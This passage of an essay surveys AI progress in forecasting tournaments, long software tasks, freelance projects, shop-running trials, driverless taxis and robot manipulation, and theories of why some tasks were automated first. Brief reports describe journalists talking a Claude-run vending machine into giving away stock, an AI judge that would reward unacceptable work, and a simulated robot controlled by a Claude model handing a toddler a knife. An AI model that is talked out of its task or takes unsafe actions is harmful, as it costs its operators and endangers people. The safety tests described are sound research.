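Records of world politics are less tidy than those of horse racing. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said she would not trust today's AI to forecast global affairs reliably, because such events depend heavily on human decisions and often follow no predictable pattern. Those are reasons to distrust human forecasters too, so it is more useful to compare AI with trained people.

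The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" (as quoted on their site, AI Snake Oil) at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly against teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

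Their reason was different from Dreyfus's. They think much of the future is unpredictable for anyone and trained people are already close to the limit, so a better forecaster could not beat them by much. A draw between machines and people would therefore fit their prediction, but not Dreyfus's report.

How much room there is for better forecasts depends on the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports games, where luck matters a lot, with whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to answer the jobs question almost with certainty.

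Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run the most direct test. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots did not see the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions, according to Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. Each question has written criteria, and events determine the answer, so the task is closely specified even though the question doesn't specify which facts are relevant.

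Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each *p* is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six tournaments.

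| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less. The gap narrowed suddenly, after a year in which the bots had shown no clear improvement against people.

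Most of the leading bots search for relevant facts instead of starting from a list. The spring winner's maker says the bot sends each question through several news and research services, asks several language models for a forecast, and combines the results. Metaculus's own bots are simpler and get only a news summary and a fixed set of instructions, such as considering what will happen if nothing changes. None of them reached the top ten that spring, so how people build a system around a model probably matters. Both bots and the professionals can still miss a quarrel that nobody has written about.

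Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held in these team contests so far. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. But the tournaments are too small to detect a modest lead. The spring result was uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, so a bot team that was two points better could easily have looked equal to the professionals. If people are as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, two points may be a large share of the possible improvement, and their word "meaningfully" leaves unclear whether a lead of that size would count.

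Individual bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In August 2026 a bot called laertes led the contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close. He also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in that spring's Cup.

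### Copying the market

Matching the best people can also be easier than it looks. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions on its test, ForecastBench, come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The copier line* points out that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the test scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that just repeated the price would have done well on those questions.

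Benter's program had to do better than agree with the public, since that earns nothing. By that standard, the strongest evidence for AI forecasters would be betting profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions Preseen's claim to have multiplied its starting money 100,000 times on the betting market Kalshi. If the claim is accurate, a return that large would be hard to explain by copying market prices, but a company's account of its own winnings is not a controlled test.

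Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, published *Not So Fast* in reply to the July announcement. The company said it had not found language models to be as good as its forecasters in client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also argued that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when good forecasters see no reason to. That is a flaw in the system's design rather than a limit on machines, since Benter's formula already kept a separate estimate and used past results to set how much weight the market received.

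Good Judgment makes a stronger point when it notes that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what its tournaments can show. Longer forecasts are much harder to test. Astral Codex Ten bought an AI forecast on a question that will not resolve until 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Another AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring but proves little, because all three may have relied on much the same information, and nobody can score them until the question resolves.

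### How long a task a model can finish

Forecasts can be scored against events, but much office work has no such test. The best-known attempt to measure progress on it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and began with the part that is easiest to score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software. They then defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

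METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 0.86. The model completes half of the 40-hour tasks, about 80% of the 8-hour ones and 36% of the 80-hour ones. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an employer can leave the model alone for a week and expect finished work. It also doesn't mean that the model takes 40 hours.

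Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and are scored by a program. Progress on them has been very fast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra was completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

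The same report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year. *METR time horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, had found the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

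The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early progress less impressive and the recent progress more impressive.

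The first objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic, and none of this answers it. Employees rarely get complete instructions and a program that checks their answers.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

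The briefs leave many decisions to the worker. One asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recording of the voiceover. Another asks for a 3D model and realistic images, in two colours of gold, of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The evaluators decide, as a client would, whether the result is acceptable.

When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase may come from better conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until the problems it found were fixed or the budget ran out.

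Opus 4.6's results show how much a tidy test can overstate performance on messy work. It could finish about half of METR's software tasks that take people 12 hours, but it succeeded on only 4.17% of the freelance projects. The length of freelance work doesn't fully explain the difference, because success rates on those projects do not fall as the human working time rises. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playing through a video game to test it.

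The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them. They adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of people, but it greatly overrated newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the client had asked for was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D model would see this, but agents are still bad at opening and inspecting such files. Training models to satisfy this AI judge would therefore reward some work that no client would accept.

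### Running a shop

A shop's profit, like the result of a poker match, is a definite score that nobody needs to judge. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed it to make a profit but gave few details about how. The model chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

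Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude lost money running a shop. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and gave staff discounts when nearly all its customers were staff. Later that year, newer Claude models with better record-keeping and stricter procedures mostly made money in the same kind of shop. But when The Wall Street Journal installed a vending machine run by Claude in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console. The newspaper's article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), reports a loss of hundreds of dollars.

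The models in these trials were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the losses are weak evidence of how current models would do, but the trials are still useful for comparing kinds of task. The shop had a clear goal and an exact score, but its customers could invent new ways to get free goods. The journalists exploited the shop's weaknesses roughly as attackers had exploited KataGo's, except that the journalists needed no special training to find them.

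### Work that an employer would accept

In October, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch wrote out the standards it expects of its employees and scored the models against them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

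Work that meets two-thirds of an employer's requirements may still be unusable. A chart with clear labels and good colours has to be sent back if one number is wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI ability.

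Hong and colleagues give three reasons why results on ordinary benchmarks look better than this. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for a particular test. Real tasks also require a worker to find out what the job involves before starting it.

People also have to review the work that AI produces. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review it any faster. This reflects the workplace's limited capacity for review as much as the model's limitations, since more code would reach users if it were reliable enough to need less review.

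The gap is closing on work with a deliverable that a client can inspect. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, although Fable 5 still failed on five out of six projects. The average obscures large differences between types of work, since an agent may already be good enough for a firm that needs web pages but not for one that needs animation.

### Judging ideas

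It is much less clear that models are catching up on deciding what is worth doing. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

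OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data, according to Faisal. One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model to choose the better of two research proposals. It could reward the model for agreeing with experts, but an expert's preference doesn't prove that a proposal would have worked, and the model would be penalized whenever it was right and the experts were wrong. The laboratory could instead carry out both projects and reward the model for picking the more successful one. That might take a year and would settle only one comparison, while a proof checker could check a huge number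 of attempted proofs in the same time.

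## Cars and robots

A team training a robot to load a dishwasher also has to wait for results, because each attempt takes a minute or two. A bad attempt may also break a plate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

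The usual explanation, also Moravec's, is evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these skills very good and almost effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. They then assume that what they find hard must also be hard for a machine.

This explains why people misjudge tasks, but it is a poor guide to the order in which machines learn them. Seeing and hearing are very old abilities too, yet neural networks became good at recognising photographs and speech years before they could prove hard theorems. The paradox has held up better for movement than for perception.

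### Promises and forecasts

The car industry expected driverless cars soon. In 2016 Ford promised to put a car with no steering wheel or pedals into a commercial ride service by 2021. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces twenty such forecasts that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for eighteen of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those eighteen had come true, even late.

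People have been promising household robots for even longer. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who built Cog at MIT, published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most give the earliest year he thought something could happen. The robot entries below follow his mid-2026 scoring in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

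| Forecast | Not before | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within some area | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 for a laboratory demonstration | No demonstration |
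| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 for a laboratory demonstration, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |

A forecast of "not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens earlier, and it is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2080. Brooks still deserves credit for his forecasts of this kind, because many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

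In Scientific American's 2022 article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Gary Marcus complained that companies had demonstrated and publicised too many products, including driverless cars, that they "never delivered". His main example was a Tesla on Autopilot that drove straight at a worker carrying a stop sign until the human driver intervened. The system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it had not learned how to respond to the combination.

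"Never" was already too strong, since Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. But events in 2023 seemed to prove Marcus right. A taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and later closed it. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) noted that sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets.

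### Why practice is harder outside a game

A simulator for Go needs only the rules of the game, but a simulator for a robot arm has to model physical contact. Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that simulations could teach a robot arm basic physics but missed the details of how surfaces touch, so learning to screw on a bottle cap required practice with real bottles. The cap has to sit level before its thread will catch, and the right force depends on friction and on how far the plastic bends. A robot trained in a simulator with slightly wrong friction may jam the cap every time.

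Driving has a similar problem with bad weather, cyclists and, in a stranger case from the article, a bird that flies directly at the car's camera. It is also hard to define a driverless car's goal. A Go program needs to win, while a driverless car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and give the right weight to human life when outcomes are uncertain.

Practice in the physical world is slow. AlphaGo Zero played five million games in three days. If each attempt at a bottle cap takes 30 seconds, one robot working day and night needs almost five years to make five million attempts. Physical practice can also be dangerous. A program can lose a game of Go without harming anyone, but a car learning about pedestrians by trial and error could injure or kill them.

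Rare events make progress hard even to measure. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car is exactly as dangerous, the chance that a fleet of them covers *n* miles without a death is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}$$

Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering about 300 million miles without a death. A company would need to drive that far without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars were safer than people. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

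### How driverless taxis cope

Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has mapped in detail. The software starts with a record of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so it mainly has to deal with whatever is moving or has changed.

The company also collects data from the whole fleet. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 80 years to encounter a kind of event that happens once in a million miles, while a fleet that covers a million miles a day will record one daily. Engineers can replay these events and vary them, for instance by making the cyclist faster. They can also train a neural network on recorded drives to generate realistic traffic. This learned simulator makes practice much cheaper, but it is likely to be least accurate about events the fleet has seldom recorded, where practice would be most useful.

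People deal with much of what remains. Brooks describes three groups who do this at Waymo. Customer agents talk to passengers. Gig workers, who earn around $20 a job, close doors that passengers have left open. Remote staff look at the car's camera images and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right, but they don't steer. Brooks says cars are believed to need their help every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure.

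Remote help requires few staff as long as cars get into trouble at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight cars will need help at any moment, and 15 helpers will usually be enough. If something makes every car need a minute of help every ten minutes, the average rises to 100 cars at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sends staff a request to confirm this, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

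### Driverless rides in 2026

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which is a problem for the business more than for the technology.

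Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars. The service areas with a published estimate cover roughly 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of the land area of the United States. That percentage understates the achievement, because taxis are most useful where people live close together. Waymo is also expanding quickly. In late October it was adding almost 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

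The best-known safety comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In 2025 they compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a difference takes far fewer miles than the 300 million calculated above. But most of the miles were on ordinary streets, so the result provides little evidence about safety on freeways.

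Freeways are still difficult for Waymo, which according to Brooks took its cars off them in May 2026 after several safety incidents. He also blames Waymo for hours-long traffic jams in northern San Francisco on 4 July, when crowds came to see the fireworks. It is also unclear how well Waymo's cars will handle snow. At the start of the year the company had made no promise about cities where snow regularly settles, but it has since opened in Denver, where this is its first winter of public service.

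The executives were therefore wrong by several years about driverless taxis, and the car they predicted, which anyone could buy and send anywhere, still doesn't exist. Marcus's complaint was fair to most of the industry in 2022, but it was out of date about two years later, when Waymo was carrying ordinary passengers around San Francisco. The view of the sceptics who felt validated at the end of 2023 became outdated even sooner, because they had judged the whole technology by one company's failure.

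Brooks's record on cars is mixed. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had said would not exist before 2032. He does not count this as a miss, because everyone in 2018 was promising cars that needed no human help. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". This is partly fair, since a car that needs advice every few miles is not what the industry had promised. But a passenger can now cross the city with nobody in the driver's seat, so the forecast would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to plan a taxi business.

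His forecast about 50 cities looks much more likely to hold. For this one he agreed to count services with remote help, and he still expected to be right because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities at the end of 2026 to 50 a year later. Waymo passed ten sooner than that, but it would still have to more than triple its total during 2027 to reach 50.

### What a service area closes off

Restricting the service area makes driving more like a formal domain in some ways. A company can map every lane and traffic light in advance and avoid freeways or heavy snow, but it can't list everything that could happen on the streets where its cars drive.

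Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried to squeeze past a FedEx driver on his steep street in San Francisco while the driver was moving a nine-foot load onto the lift at the back of a truck. Brooks had to walk straight at the car three times to make it back up. He thinks the car could have injured the FedEx driver, and that any human motorist would have understood the situation and turned around. The Waymo eventually did turn, and he infers that a remote helper had told it to. The car's map included the street, but maps don't include temporary obstacles such as a load sticking out of a truck.

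This is the kind of fact Dreyfus had in mind when he argued that nobody can list in advance what is relevant. Waymo's cars handle most such facts without a list, which counts against his claim that a digital computer could not do this. But the cars depend on a person to recognise what matters in some of the remaining cases, so the service is weaker evidence than it would be if they drove alone. How much weaker depends mainly on how often staff do more than confirm what the software proposed.

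Driving is also easier to automate because a car that meets something unfamiliar can usually slow down, stop and wait. This is seldom dangerous on a city street, but it is riskier on a freeway, where other drivers don't expect a stationary car. The San Francisco power cut showed that stopping causes problems in cities too when hundreds of cars do it at once.

### Robot hands

A robot that drops a plate can't undo the mistake by stopping. Most robot developers now use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 also reasons in words before it moves. When told to sort laundry by colour, it first works out that white clothes go in the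 white bin and everything else in the black one, then plans how to pick up a red sweater.

Eight years after Finn gave the example of the bottle cap, a similar task was still hard for robots. In tests of Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands managed to unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but to screw one in just 36% of the time, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The threads are already lined up when a robot unscrews a bulb, but it has to line them up itself to screw one in, which depends on the details of contact that Finn said simulators miss. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledged that it was still working towards human levels of precision and speed.

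Gemini Robotics 2.5, the next version, came out in November. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model it was compared with failed every attempt at both tasks. These figures come from *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Google DeepMind also tried the model at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Another model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

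This proof of concept ran on working production lines, so it is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time. A factory also resembles Waymo's service areas because the company chooses the place and the parts and can keep both much the same from day to day.

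### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

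| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. All the models could walk the robot to its goal, but none could do the housework reliably. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

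One of the ten tasks was to find a checkmate in one move and play it on a board. Any chess program can find such a move instantly, so the difficulty is in picking up the piece and putting it down in the right place. This fits the pattern Moravec described, but the pattern isn't uniform, because the abacus task also requires small, exact movements. Clothes may be harder mainly because they are limp and change shape as the robot lifts them. All ten tasks took place in a simulator, so the scores may be too high for those that depend on touch.

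Progress has been unusually fast since September. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot control systems, covers five tests the company has followed since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of the tasks at least four times in five, up from 17% a year earlier. By November the figure was 43%.

Playground's headline figure is a more than ninefold gain, over three months, in the odds that the best system beats an older one called π0. Those odds rose from about 11 to 1 to 104 to 1, which means the share of comparisons the best system wins rose only from 92% to 99%. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

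More surprisingly, language models take first and second place in this ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Their makers trained them mostly on text, images and problems with checkable answers, including much programming and mathematics. Some of what they learned evidently carries over to moving a robot, at least when the model can write code to do it. The transfer claim was right about Deep Blue and AlphaZero's individual networks, but it fits the models of late 2026 poorly.

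However, abilities carry over unevenly, and a model that recognizes a danger in writing may miss it when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios, but with the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Failures in these tests often happened because the models misunderstood what was around them. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

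Brooks's forecasts about robots have held so far, by a wider margin than his forecasts about cars. He most recently predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Playground calculates that, if the pace since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, for about $12 each. Both could be right, because a robot can pass a test slowly, with a simple gripper, on objects chosen for it. The head of one humanoid robot company predicts that 10% of American households will have a humanoid robot by 2030, which will be easier to check.

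## Explanations of why some tasks fell first

By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics but could not reliably load a dishwasher. Moravec's paradox fits both results, but not the whole order in which machines learned tasks. Writers have proposed other explanations, which can be tested on the same cases.

The oldest explanation is that machines master tasks with explicit rules. This fits chess and Go, but little that machines have mastered since. Neural networks learned to translate and to predict protein structures without usable rules for either. Conversely, mathematics had explicit rules long before machines could find many hard proofs. Explicit rules help because a program can use them to practise or to check its work, but other things can serve the same purpose, such as an archive of measured protein structures.

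### A stable world

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, thinks stability is the important factor. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, explains his *stable-world principle*, which is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with a lot of data. In *Psychological AI*, he gives chess and Go as examples and contrasts them with ill-defined situations that can change in unexpected ways.

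His main evidence is Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. Google's engineers analysed about 50 million search terms, tested 450 million algorithms and chose one that used 45 terms. In spring 2009 swine flu arrived out of season, and the algorithm missed it because it had learned that people catch flu in winter. The engineers then increased the number of terms to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, partly because healthy people were searching out of curiosity. Google closed the service in 2015.

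Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses only last week's figure, predicting that flu's share of visits will be the same this week. Over eight years, that share averaged 1.8%. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the rule's by 0.20.

This is embarrassing for Google, but it is weak evidence about complex algorithms in general. A complex program could start from last week's figure and use the searches only to adjust it, much as Benter's betting program used the public odds. Google also wanted to be faster than the official reports, and the simple rule can't be applied until they are published.

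World events are a harder test, since they are about as unstable as anything people try to predict. By summer 2026, the bots in Metaculus's tournaments were about level with the team of professional forecasters, but they should have stayed well behind if Gigerenzer is right. He could reply that the bots follow his advice about recent data, since they look up the latest news before they forecast. But he also advised keeping things simple, and the bots are extremely complex programs.

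It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are stable. El Podcast's notes to an interview with Gigerenzer list translation, along with chess, as an area where AI works. Translation is stable in the sense that grammar changes slowly, but Bar-Hillel chose it as his example of a task beyond machines because a sentence can be about anything. If people call a task stable only after a machine has learned it, no evidence could disprove the principle.

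Driving fits the principle better. Waymo makes its cars' environment more stable by mapping the streets and limiting where the cars go, and the service broke down when a power cut put out the traffic lights at thousands of junctions at once. Mathematics fits badly, because its rules don't change and machines still took decades to make much progress in it.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further than Gigerenzer. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person across most tasks, is mathematically impossible. William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

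Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. Emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They say no such model of a complex system is possible, mainly because averaging the system's behaviour over space and time loses essential information, and because its next step depends on far more than the last one or two steps. They count language as a complex system too, and turbulence as one of the simplest.

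Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith claim that something is logically impossible but offer evidence only that nobody knows how to do it yet. Computer scientists have real impossibility proofs. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They admit that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but cite leading figures, the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, as having ruled out a big enough revolution. Even the textbook on complex systems that they rely on calls it "incorrect" to say that such systems can never be understood.

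He also doubts that AGI requires emulating a brain, because a program can produce the same results as a person by a different method. AI's record supports him on this point. Deep Blue did not search the way Kasparov did, and AlphaFold's developers did not build it by copying a biologist's brain.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Weather is a good test, since the atmosphere is turbulent and forecast errors do grow roughly exponentially at first. Suppose a forecast starts with a hurricane's position wrong by 25 kilometres, and the error doubles every two days. The error is 100 kilometres after four days, which is small enough for a useful warning, but 3,200 kilometres after two weeks, which makes the forecast worthless. Meteorologists have long made useful hurricane forecasts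 a few days ahead, and neural networks trained on past weather now make them too. Exponential error limits how far ahead a forecast is useful, but forecasters can make a new one from fresh measurements the next day.

Conversation allows the same kind of correction, since a person who gets a confusing reply can ask again. Landgrebe and Smith thought no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. They also expected machines to keep failing to understand puns, but chatbots now routinely explain them.

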